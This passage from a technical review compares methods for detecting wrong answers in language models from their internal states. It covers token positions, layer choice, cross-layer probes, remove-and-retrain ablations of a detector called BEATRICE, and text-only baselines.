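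*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested that situation with directions fitted at the last token. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score did worse than reading the last token alone in all six comparisons, which covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models. On truthfulness, the loss was as large as 0.10 AUROC. For sentiment, averaging beat the last token by 0.006 to 0.015 in all three models, but the differences were not statistically significant. Averaging may suit sentiment better because many words in a text can carry it, whereas correctness can depend on a single name. The study did not fit directions on all the tokens, so it doesn't show how well a probe trained for pooling would do.

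### Counting tokens from the start or the end

A rule such as "read the fifth token" finds the answer in some responses and misses it in others. If it lands on an uninformative token in half of the responses, AUROC drops from 0.85 to about 0.69, estimated roughly using the bell curves from the averaging example. A real probe could do worse, since it would also have to learn its weights from this mixture of tokens.

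A detector can avoid choosing a position by scoring many short stretches of text and flagging the response if any of them looks wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, compared this approach with fixed positions in Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. Their detector combined hidden states with features from attention and token probabilities. They tested it on news summaries and HaluEval, a benchmark of factual and fabricated answers, and measured accuracy instead of AUROC.

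| Reading, Llama-2-7B | News summaries | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 51% | 53% |
| Last token | 53% | 51% |
| All tokens combined | 52% | 51% |
| Each token separately | 68% | 74% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 78% | 81% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 85% | 87% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 83% | 82% |

Windows of four tokens also did best for Vicuna-7B, with 87% and 89%. Wang and colleagues suggest that scoring single tokens suffers from noisy labels. In a response that names the wrong capital, for instance, "The" would be labeled wrong along with the city. False alarms may also contribute. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of tokens and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one token in 64% of correct 20-token responses. Scoring windows gives the detector fewer chances to err and more text for each judgment.

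The scores for the fixed positions are suspiciously low, barely above guessing, while the other studies found a usable signal at the last token in most cases. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, hidden states alone gave 76% accuracy on HaluEval. The detectors for the fixed positions may have failed to learn from so many combined features. The comparison among windows is more convincing than the large gap between windows and the last token.

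### Choosing among thirty answers

All the AUROC values so far compare answers to different questions, so a probe can score well partly by detecting which questions are easy rather than which answers are correct. Orgad and colleagues removed this shortcut in another experiment. They sampled 30 answers to each question, scored each one with the probe at the last exact answer token, and kept the answer with the highest score.

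They compared this with three other ways of choosing: taking the model's default answer (the most probable token at each step), picking one of the 30 at random, and taking the most frequent answer. They also sorted the questions by the pattern of the 30 answers. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly for the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA.

| Questions | Default answer | Random pick | Most frequent | Probe's pick |
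|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Right in at least half of the samples, with some errors | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Same wrong answer in at least half, right answer at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| A right and a wrong answer about equally common | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| More than ten different answers, right one at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |

In the bottom three groups, the probe's pick was right 33 to 38 percentage points more often than a random pick. One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. The model answered Caerleon 29 times and the correct answer, Blaenavon, only once, but the probe picked Blaenavon. Orgad and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the effect, but the group averages show that the probe's success was not limited to it.

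A probe at the end-of-question token could not have produced these choices, because it would give all 30 samples the same score. The improvement over the random column must therefore come from something the probe reads after the responses diverge. The last generated token also comes after that point, but Orgad and colleagues used only the answer token in this test.

Overall, the probe's picks are 4 points more accurate than the most frequent answer, a much smaller gain than in those three groups. The probe doesn't help much on most questions, and when the model is mostly right, choosing the probe's pick over the most frequent answer lowers accuracy by 10 points. Sorting questions into these groups requires knowing the right answers, so it can't be done in advance for new questions. The most frequent answer scores 0% in the third row because of how that group is defined, so the random pick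 is a fairer comparison there.

Results also varied by model and task. On Math, the instruction-tuned Mistral model scored 70% with the probe and 57% with the most frequent answer, while the instruction-tuned Llama model scored 91% with both. On TriviaQA, the base Mistral model scored slightly lower with the probe (62%) than with the most frequent answer (65%). For this model, the answer's token probabilities were also as informative as the probe.

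A probe can distinguish between responses to the same question before the answer is complete. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that run the same layers several times for each token. After 48 tokens, before either response had stated an answer, the probe separated right from wrong responses to the same question with an AUROC of 0.74, although with only 73 pairs the 95% interval ran from 0.64 to 0.83. In a second set of 237 pairs, the right response stated its final answer later than the wrong one 78% of the time. The probe may therefore have detected how soon the model would answer rather than whether the answer would be right.

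## Comparing layers, and why middle layers often read best

A layer sweep trains a separate probe on each layer while keeping the reading position fixed. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* ran such sweeps on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The best layer was consistently an intermediate one, but which one depended on the model and the dataset, so a layer number copied from another study may give a mediocre probe.

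### Choosing a layer from the shape of the data

The obvious way to choose a layer is to train a probe on every layer and keep the best one. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* looked for a shortcut, a measurable property that indicates a good layer. It tested six measures from earlier work, including curvature (how sharply the path of hidden states bends from one token to the next) and how consistent a probe's gradients are across examples. None worked reliably, so it proposed a new measure based on intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe how the states vary.

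A state holds thousands of numbers, but the states from many responses may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions. The study estimates that number from distances alone. For each state, it divides the distance to the second-nearest state by the distance to the nearest one. If the states fill $d$ dimensions, the share of these ratios that fall below $\mu$ is

$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}.$$

Half of the ratios are then below $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in twenty, so ratios closer to 1 indicate a higher dimension.

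Intrinsic dimension tends to peak once in the middle of a model and again, often higher, near the output. The study's hypothesis is that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning and the late one reflects the wording of the next token. Its rule, FEPoID, therefore selects the first peak from the bottom of the model, skipping any peak after which the dimension climbs steadily and ends up higher within a set number of layers, usually seven.

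The table shows average AUROC at the last generated token for two instruction-tuned models, on five question-answering datasets and two summarization datasets.

| How the layer was chosen | Llama-3.1-8B, questions | Mistral-7B, questions | Llama-3.1-8B, summaries | Mistral-7B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak (FEPoID) | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
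| Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Most consistent gradients | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

A bad choice of layer can lower AUROC by more than 0.1, but on questions the new rule is hardly better than picking the layer whose probe has the lowest validation loss. On TriviaQA with the Llama model it did worse, with an AUROC of 0.752 against 0.786. The rule needs no labels, but anyone training a correctness probe already has them, and the time saved is about 20 seconds for all 32 layers. The rule's advantage on summaries is larger, but it might shrink against a better baseline, because a probe's loss also depends on how well its probabilities are calibrated, which AUROC does not measure. The natural baseline would be to pick the layer with the highest validation AUROC, but the study did not include it.

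The evidence for the hypothesis about meaning is weak. The study trained linear probes on the chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B and on the three layers on each side of it. If the chosen layer were special for meaning, probes for the topic of a news article should peak there, but all seven layers scored between 0.983 and 0.984. On one dataset, PsiLoQA, the correctness scores fell from 0.885 at the chosen layer to 0.792 at the next, then rose to 0.856 at the one after. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a signal is unlikely to vanish and return within two layers. Unstable probe training is a more likely cause, and it would also make it harder to tell which layer is best.

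### Where the best layer falls

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) probed every layer of three chat models at the last token of the answer. The answers came from the benchmarks, so the probes detected whether a given answer was true, not whether the model had made a mistake. *DRIFT* used the models' own answers to the WebQuestions dataset, and its detector used all the question and answer tokens at one layer.

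| Study | Model | Best layer | AUROC at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiersilan | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13 to 17 of 32 | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Aiersilan | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14 to 18 of 32 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19 to 20 of 28 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| *DRIFT* | LLaMA-2-7B | about 14 of 32 | 0.83 |
| *DRIFT* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | about 20 of 28 | 0.88 |
| *DRIFT* | Gemma-3-4B | about 28 of 35 | 0.83 |

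The ranges in the first three rows cover linear probes on three datasets. In these six rows, "middle" means anywhere from 40% to 80% of the way up the model. The two studies agree on Qwen2.5-7B despite their different designs, which suggests that the peak depends partly on the model. *PARALLAX* (2026), which tests hallucination detectors for artifacts of benchmark construction, finds the signal later still, with an AUROC of 0.741 at 20% of the depth and 0.898 at 85%. It cites Marks and Tegmark for the view that truth is represented in the upper third of a model, although they read layer 15 of 40. Probes for a different question, whether a math problem can be solved at all, show the same general shape. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), these probes typically peaked in middle-to-late layers, such as layer 16 of LLaMA-8B, and then leveled off or declined slightly.

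These figures identify the best layer only roughly. Aiersilan tested on 80 of the 400 answers in each dataset, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, which is more than the usual difference between neighboring layers. The curves were also flat around their peaks. On a fourth dataset, made of simple true and false statements, the Llama model's best linear probe was at layer 32, the last layer, but only because several late layers had nearly perfect scores.

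Such plateaus help explain why fixing the layer in advance lowers performance so little. Aiersilan estimates that using one layer per model for all the datasets would lower the score by at most 0.02. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* set the layer in advance at about 44% of the depth in three models. In a later sweep of ten depths, that layer's AUROC, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004 of the best layer's in every model.

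### What the output layer loses

Most of these studies plot the final layer's score as one point on a curve. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) give the scores as numbers for eight vision-language models, which answer questions about an image. They trained small neural networks to predict wrong answers from the state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

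| Model | Earliest layer | 1/4 of depth | 1/2 of depth | 3/4 of depth | Final layer | Loss from best to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.717 | 0.812 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.935 | none |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.500 | 0.845 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.922 | 0.915 | 0.007 |
| Molmo-V1-7B | 0.768 | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.935 | 0.919 | 0.017 |
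| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.504 | 0.897 | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.026 |
| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.931 | 0.903 | 0.027 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.862 | 0.830 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.896 | 0.030 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.672 | 0.662 | 0.614 | 0.648 | 0.614 | 0.058 |

Gemma3-12B is a clear exception to the rule that middle layers give the best readings, because its score rises all the way to the output. Kogilathota and colleagues call this rise the typical pattern, but no other model in their table shows it. FastVLM-7B is an exception in the opposite direction, with its best reading at the earliest layer tested, but none of its layers gives a good probe at this token.

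The other six models peak at half or three-quarters of the depth and lose 0.018 on average by the final layer, so a probe on the output layer is usually only a little worse than the best one. The loss is much smaller than the average gap of 0.10 between the answer token and the last generated token in Orgad and colleagues' tests of an instruction-tuned Mistral model. The two figures come from different models and tasks, but they suggest that the token is the better choice to tune for someone who has time to tune only one.

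Some of these differences may be noise. Only about 200 of the 2,000 validation answers were wrong, so gaps below about 0.01 mean little.

The probes may also have learned to recognize the kind of question. The 10,000 questions came from six benchmarks, and error rates ranged from 6% on one type of task to 47% on another. Within single types, the final-layer AUROC averaged over the models was between 0.46 and 0.86, below the overall average of 0.87. Three of the models already reached 0.86 at the earliest layer, where they had barely processed the question. If much of the score comes from question type, the table is weaker evidence of where a signal of correctness gets lost.

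### Why the signal can rise and then fall

The rise occurs because a single token's hidden state can gain information about correctness as depth increases. In the response about Connecticut, the hidden state at "ford" starts with little more than that piece of a word. Judging the answer requires at least the rest of the name and the question, and attention has to bring both to this position. All the hidden states in a layer together can't gain information about correctness with depth, because each layer computes its states only from those of the layer below.

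*DRIFT* explains the fall by arguing that a model's last layers turn its states into a choice of next token and discard signals of confidence that this choice doesn't need. It compares the model to a student who knows that an answer is a guess but doesn't write that on the exam paper. Kogilathota and colleagues propose much the same explanation for vision-language models. In the Hartford example, the final state at "ford" has to predict a comma or a full stop, and that choice doesn't depend on whether Hartford is the capital.

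*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* reports an image experiment that fits this account. It probed a vision model trained on one set of labeled photographs for the object categories of another set, and accuracy rose through every layer to the last. The model's training objective and the probe's task were nearly the same, so training did not push the last layers to drop the information the probe needed. The account also predicts that the output layer will lose less at the token just before an answer, where the model's confidence affects which answer it picks. The small losses in the table from Kogilathota and colleagues come from that position, but a proper test would run the same sweep before and after the answer in one model.

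A lower score at the last layer still doesn't show that the model has discarded anything. A later layer could do one of three things to the signal:

- It could cancel the signal, which would remove it from that token's state.
- It could leave the signal in place and add unrelated variation along the same direction.
- It could re-encode the signal in a nonlinear form.

Added variation alone can lower AUROC substantially. Suppose the average scores of right and wrong answers are 1.5 standard deviations apart in a middle layer, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. If later layers add independent variation of the same size to the score, the standard deviation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The separation then falls to 1.06 standard deviations and AUROC to 0.77, even though the averages are as far apart as before. A retrained probe can recover some of the loss by giving less weight to the noisiest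 directions, if it has enough examples to identify them.

Re-encoding is probably not the main cause. A small neural network can pick up many patterns that a linear probe misses, but *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* used such networks, with 9,000 training examples per question-answering dataset, and performance still peaked in the middle layers. The detector in *DRIFT*, a small transformer, also performed worse in later layers. Aiersilan compared linear and nonlinear probes directly and found nearly identical curves, but with only about 280 training answers per dataset, the nonlinear probe had little chance to learn more than the linear one.

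Part of the fall may come from how researchers train the probes. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, the individual numbers in the hidden state had an average variance of about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model. The same weight penalty or learning rate acts very differently at such different scales. The scale can also change from layer to layer within a model, so a sweep that doesn't rescale the states may favor some layers for reasons unrelated to correctness.

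*DRIFT* tries to support its account with larger models. It expects their internal states and output to differ more, which should make the detector more effective. When Qwen2.5 grew from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, AUROC stayed level on WebQuestions and rose on MMLU-Pro. A second measure, the model's average accuracy as the detector rejects more and more doubtful answers, rose by 12.7 points on MMLU-Pro. But a larger model answers more questions correctly, which raises this measure even if the detector is no better. The experiment also didn't measure the gap between middle and final layers, which the account is about.

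A more direct test would be to predict a good middle-layer probe's score from the final state at the same token. If that worked, the final state would still contain the information, and the drop in probe performance would mean only that the information had become harder to read. None of these studies included this test.

### Reading several layers at once

A detector can also read every layer instead of choosing one. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) treats one token's states as a sequence from the bottom of the model to the top. Its method, CLAP, takes the last response token's state at every layer and compresses each state to 128 numbers. A small transformer processes this sequence, learning how much attention to give each layer, and a linear classifier then makes the decision.

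CLAP did only slightly better than a linear probe on the last layer alone. Its average AUROC over two sets of factual questions and one reasoning task was 0.001 to 0.025 higher, depending on which of the five models was tested. Either the last layer had lost little information about correctness at this token, or the extra layers couldn't make up for the loss.

CLAP was more useful on kinds of questions it hadn't trained on. Suresh and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, in 20 combinations. CLAP beat the last-layer probe by 1% to 6%. Compared with a probe on the layer that scored best on the training dataset, CLAP did 1% to 4% better for four models and 2% worse for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These figures imply that that layer transferred better than the last layer in four of the five models, by roughly 3% to 4%.

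The transfer was poor, which the percentages don't show. For Llama-7B, CLAP scored 0.57 on questions about cities when trained on TriviaQA, and 0.56 when trained on Natural Questions. The attention mechanism may not matter much. A simpler probe of about the same size, which compresses the layers and joins them end to end, scored 0.57 and 0.54 on the same tests and slightly beat CLAP on the datasets used for training.

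Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, combine the layers without learning any weights for them. They train linear probes on each layer's attention heads at the last prompt token, keep the best head in each layer, and average the layers' scores. Across six models and three sets of true and false statements supplied in the prompt, this average had a higher AUROC than a single layer chosen on the training data in all 18 cases, by 0.006 to 0.052. The gains were largest on the HELM benchmark, where the mean AUROC over the six models rose from 0.844 to 0.885.

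As with averaging over tokens, the gain depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Suppose each of $m$ layers gives a score with the same separation $d$ between right and wrong answers, and the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of the scores then has a separation of

$$d' = \frac{d}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/m}}.$$

When 32 layers each have an AUROC of 0.84 and a correlation of 0.7 with one another, their average reaches an AUROC of 0.88, close to the result on HELM. Even an unlimited number of layers would barely improve on this, because the layers share most of their errors.

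Unequal weights could in principle do better, since some layers read better than others. The best linear weights are $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ hold the layers' average scores for the two classes and $\Sigma$ describes how their scores vary together within a class. Guo and colleagues derive how much these weights can raise the separation above that of the plain average, as a ratio $R$:

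$$R^2 = \chi^2 + \frac{(1-t)^2}{1-\theta}.$$

Here $\chi$ measures how well the differences between layers separate the classes, $\theta$ is the share of the average's random variation that those differences can predict, and $t$ measures the overlap between the two effects. If the differences separate the classes only because they rise and fall with the average, then $\chi^2 = t = \theta$ and $R = 1$, so weighting the layers does not help. The estimates of $R$ ranged from 1.02 to 1.12. The differences between layers carried some signal, but the average already contained most of it.

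Learning the weights also requires enough data to estimate $\Sigma$, which has 528 separate entries for 32 layers. With all the training data, learned weights and equal weights gave AUROC values within 0.007 of each other. With a sixteenth of the data, learned weights did worse than equal weights in every case, by up to 0.092, unless Guo and colleagues pulled the estimates towards a simpler form.

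Averaging also removes the risk of picking a poor layer. For Qwen2.5-7B on HELM, choosing a layer using five overlapping portions of the training data gave five different layers. For Mistral-Small-24B, the most frequent choice was layer 18 on HELM but layer 39 (the last of its 40 layers, counting from 0) on another benchmark.

The comparison probably overstates how much averaging would improve an ordinary correctness probe. The single-layer probe read one attention head, a small part of what the model computes at that layer, while the average used a head from every layer. A probe on a full hidden state would have been a stronger baseline. When Guo and colleagues averaged probes on full states instead of heads, AUROC on HELM rose by another 0.018 to 0.023 in five models, so the full states held useful information for that benchmark that the heads lacked.

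Only one of their benchmarks, TruthfulQA, tested the models' own answers. The averaged detector scored between 0.71 and 0.81 on it and beat the other detectors for five of the six models. However, the other detectors differed from it in other ways besides how they combined layers, and the controlled comparison with a single layer covered only the supplied statements.

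## Removing the answer tokens and retraining the detector

To test whether a position holds information a detector couldn't get elsewhere, researchers can remove that position from the detector's input, retrain the detector, and measure how far its performance falls. Comparing probes at different positions only shows how well a probe does when it reads each one alone.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this procedure for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and called it remove and retrain. In one experiment they blanked out a random 90% of each photograph in ImageNet, a large labeled collection. A network trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of the blanked ones correctly, while a network trained on blanked photographs classified 63.5% correctly, compared with the 76.7% that networks reach on intact photographs.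 Most of the drop in accuracy without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the blanked images rather than from lost information.

Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to the question, the retrieved passages and the answer.

### The detector and its data

The study used Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers according to its developer, Qwen. The model answered each question twice, once from memory ("closed-book") and once with supporting passages in the prompt. The training set had 10,000 questions each from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, which all require combining several facts. Another 1,500 questions from these three datasets formed the in-domain test. PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which mostly ask for single facts, were used only for testing.

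A larger Qwen model graded every answer with three different prompts, and Liu and colleagues dropped the 2.3% of questions on which the grades differed. They also graded 100 answers blind themselves, and 98 of their grades matched the labels.

The detector, BEATRICE, reads four kinds of signal at each token:

- the hidden state after layer 17, the best layer on validation data
- five numbers from the next-token probabilities, such as the probability of the token the model chose
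- the size of what each attention part and MLP adds to the residual stream, and how far it pushes the model towards the chosen token
- how much attention flows between the spans, and how concentrated it is, for each attention head

A small convolutional network condenses each span into one vector, and another network turns these vectors into a score. Liu and colleagues trained one such encoder for each of the 15 combinations of signals, then used validation data to pick three encoders per setting and merged their outputs. In the closed-book setting, hidden states alone gave an in-domain AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.839 for the full detector. A detector without hidden states reached 0.832, though on TriviaQA it scored only 0.825, compared with 0.874.

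Liu and colleagues also built the detector for Gemma 4 E4B, using the same selection procedure, and it scored 0.936 closed-book and 0.935 with passages. They report the removal test only for Qwen.

### The cost of losing each span

For the test, they set one span's features to zero, retrained the detector and measured AUROC again.

| Setting | Span removed | In-domain | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
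|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Closed-book | Question | 0.837 | 0.920 | 0.818 | 0.882 |
| Closed-book | Answer | 0.831 | 0.911 | 0.803 | 0.842 |
| With passages | None | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |
| With passages | Passages | 0.927 | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.925 |
| With passages | Question | 0.926 | 0.943 | 0.880 | 0.927 |
| With passages | Answer | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.884 | 0.903 |

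Removing the answer tokens lowered the detector's performance the most in six of the eight comparisons, with the largest drops on TriviaQA. The two exceptions had passages in the prompt. In those, removing the question lowered performance slightly more than removing the answer, by 0.005 against 0.004 on PopQA and 0.016 against 0.012 on Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, removing the passages also lowered it more than removing the answer. The paper's description of removing the answer as "consistently the most damaging cut" is therefore too strong. Its claim that removing the question or the passages lowers performance by at most 0.006 holds except on Natural Questions with passages in the prompt.

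Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these differences. When they compared the full detector with the version that reads only hidden states, the 95% intervals were ±0.006 to ±0.011. By that standard, the TriviaQA losses are clear and the closed-book in-domain loss of 0.008 is borderline. The two exceptions are too small to show that the question matters more than the answer, but they do show that the answer's advantage can vanish.

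This could plausibly happen on Natural Questions, where the passages lowered the model's accuracy from 43% to 33% and 45% of its wrong answers appeared word for word in them. Such an answer can look well supported while answering a different question, so a detector may need the question to notice the mismatch. The attention features were especially unreliable on wrong answers that appeared in the passages. When these features changed an encoder's decision about one, the new decision was right 11% of the time in-domain and never on Natural Questions or TriviaQA.

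The paper doesn't make clear whether the features were also zeroed at test time. It describes zeroing them "at training time" and leaving the evaluation unchanged. If the features came back at test time, the detector would receive input it had never learned to handle, which is the problem retraining should prevent. The losses are so small that Liu and colleagues probably zeroed the features in both training and testing.

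### How much the spans overlap

The closed-book prompt has only two spans, the question and the answer, so removing one leaves the detector with only the other's features. In-domain, the detector scores 0.831 with the question alone and 0.837 with the answer alone, nearly as high as the 0.839 it scores with both.

The bell-curve model of probe scores gives a sense of how much the two must share. If the spans separate right from wrong answers by $d_1$ and $d_2$ standard deviations, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the best linear combination has a separation of

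$$d = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

The two scores correspond to separations of about 1.35 and 1.39. If their errors were independent, combining them would give an AUROC of 0.915. The observed AUROC is 0.839, which implies that the errors have a correlation of about 0.92. The evidence is therefore largely redundant across positions, though the answer tokens have a small advantage.

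Some of this redundancy follows from the setup. The answer's states can repeat any information in the question's states. The model also always picked the most probable token, so a detector using only the question's states could in principle predict correctness as well as one using the answer's states.

A detector can also raise its in-domain score by recognizing which dataset a question comes from, which it can do from any span. The model answered 38% of the HotpotQA questions correctly from memory but 14% of the MuSiQue questions. With the original passages, the rates were 93% and 51%. A detector that recognized only the dataset would reach an AUROC of about 0.63 closed-book and 0.77 with passages. This effect shows in the full detector's scores with passages, which were 0.83, 0.87 and 0.95 on the three datasets separately but 0.93 on the pooled questions.

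Each held-out test uses a single dataset, which removes this shortcut. In these tests, the answer's features outperform the question's by 0.009 on PopQA, 0.015 on Natural Questions and 0.040 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.006 in-domain. The in-domain result therefore probably understates the advantage of the answer's features.

The "question-only" detector also has some information about the answer, which gives it an advantage. Two of the three closed-book encoders use attention features, and a question token's attention features include the attention it receives from the answer tokens. This attention is summed over all answer tokens, so it may also indicate how long the answer is. A stricter test would drop every feature that depends on the answer.

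*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also found evidence spread over several positions. It trained probes to predict whether a model would ignore, repeat or correct an error inserted into its reasoning, rather than whether its answer was correct. The probes read the model's states before, at and after the error. Removing any one of the three and retraining the probes lowered accuracy by at most 1.8 points.

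Evidence from the response is less redundant when the same question can get both right and wrong responses. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, states from the first 48 response tokens added about 0.05 AUROC to a baseline built from the question's features and the model's token probabilities. The gain was almost the same, 0.049 (95% interval 0.008 to 0.089), when the baseline also included the state at the last prompt token.

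### When the question's features get in the way

In the closed-book test, removing the question raised AUROC by 0.004 on Natural Questions and 0.008 on TriviaQA. Both changes could be noise, but they fit a larger effect that Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, found when they moved detectors to a new subject. They took the states at the last token of the question, $h_Q$, and of the answer, $h_A$, and removed the part of the answer's state that points along the question's:

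$$v_\perp = h_A - \frac{h_A \cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q \rVert^2}\, h_Q.$$

One detector used only $v_\perp$, and another also used features of the question. Adding the question features improved detection on all 16 combinations of four models and four datasets when the training and test questions came from the same sources. But when Yao and colleagues trained on general questions and tested on biomedical ones from BioASQ, the detector that used only $v_\perp$ did better for all four models, by 0.01 to 0.10 AUROC. For Qwen3-14B, adding the question features raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.874 to 0.901 but lowered it on BioASQ from 0.767 to 0.716.

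A detector can learn from the question which topics the model usually gets wrong, but that knowledge helps little on new topics. Subtracting one direction from a vector of thousands of numbers surely leaves plenty of information about the question, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the answer.

### How to read a removal result

Removing a span and retraining the detector measures what that span adds to the detector's other inputs. A large drop in performance means the other spans can't replace it, at least for this type of detector. A small drop could mean that the span carries no useful information, or that the other spans carry the same information. Hooker and colleagues warn that when several inputs are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

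For example, the passages raised Qwen's in-domain accuracy from 29% to 78%, but removing their features lowered the detector's performance by only 0.005. Attention had already carried the passages' influence into the states of the answer's tokens, where the detector could still read it. One of the three encoders in that setting also read the model's earlier closed-book answer and had never used the passages.

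The shape and size of the removed part also matter. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed a randomly chosen half of each image in a set of bird photographs. Retrained networks scored 71% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single block, because scattered pixels leave similar neighbors behind. Neither choice used information about the network, so the difference does not show what the network relied on.

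Removing a longer span of text can hurt the detector more simply because it removes more, and Liu and colleagues didn't compare their cuts with random cuts of the same length. This bias probably works against the answer, which is usually much shorter than the question. Removing the answer still hurt the detector more in most columns, which makes the evidence for the answer's importance more convincing.

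The test can't show which token within the answer matters, or whether Qwen itself uses the signal. Liu and colleagues describe their result as a map of where correctness can be read, not where the model computes it.

### When the whole response is the answer

The prompt told the model to give only the final answer. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, it would write "Hartford" and stop, so nearly every response token is an exact answer token. Choosing the right token should therefore matter much less than in long responses, where Orgad and colleagues found that it brought large gains. Results from Liu and colleagues' versions of earlier detectors support this. The table gives closed-book AUROC for Qwen.

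| Reading | In-domain | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer token (Orgad and colleagues) | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.749 | 0.828 |
| Average over tokens (Azaria and Mitchell's classifier) | 0.795 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
| Last token (Azaria and Mitchell's classifier) | 0.787 | 0.860 | 0.756 | 0.814 |

The exact answer token is no better than the last token overall. Averaging the answer tokens beat using the last token by 0.008 in-domain and by 0.029 on each held-out dataset. Both detectors use the same classifier, so the gain must come from the difference in their inputs. Averaging several answer tokens mostly cancels noise, because there is no filler among them to dilute the signal.

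The ranking isn't stable, though. In another test on all six datasets, with passages retrieved from Wikipedia, the average scored 0.852 for Qwen and the exact answer token scored 0.812. The order reversed for Gemma, with 0.806 for the average and 0.847 for the exact answer token.

### What the text alone reveals

If a classifier that reads only the text can spot wrong answers, a high AUROC from internal signals is less impressive. Liu and colleagues trained four such classifiers on the same questions, giving them the question, the answer and any passages, but nothing from inside Qwen. The strongest closed-book classifier was e5-base, a language encoder with 110 million parameters, fine-tuned for the task. The others, such as logistic regression, used word statistics.

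| Detector | Setting | In-domain | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | Closed-book | 0.785 | 0.774 | 0.676 | 0.643 |
| Fine-tuned e5-base | Closed-book | 0.831 | 0.849 | 0.771 | 0.765 |
| BEATRICE | Closed-book | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Logistic regression on words | With passages | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.819 | 0.807 |
| Fine-tuned e5-base | With passages | 0.900 | 0.814 | 0.620 | 0.637 |
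| BEATRICE | With passages | 0.932 | 0.948 | 0.896 | 0.930 |

The closed-book text classifiers scored between 0.746 and 0.831 in-domain. The best was only 0.008 below BEATRICE and well above the exact-answer probe, which scored 0.795. It also beat that probe on Natural Questions, although it had far more parameters to fit than a linear probe.

All four classifiers fell further behind BEATRICE on every held-out dataset. BEATRICE's lead over the best text classifier in each column grew to between 0.04 and 0.11 closed-book and between 0.06 and 0.12 with passages. These leads are an upper bound on how much of BEATRICE's performance depends on access to the model's internals, because a stronger text classifier could only shrink them. The bound applies only to BEATRICE, and a better internal detector could have a larger lead.

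Other studies also find that much of a detector's score can be obtained without the model's internal states. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a question correctly, using only a small sentence encoder's output for the question. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the classifier scored 0.826, against 0.888 for a probe on Llama's own states. Llama got nearly everything right in some subject areas and nearly everything wrong in others, so recognizing the subject was often enough to predict the result. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested on different subjects, the classifier fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703, which roughly doubled the probe's lead.

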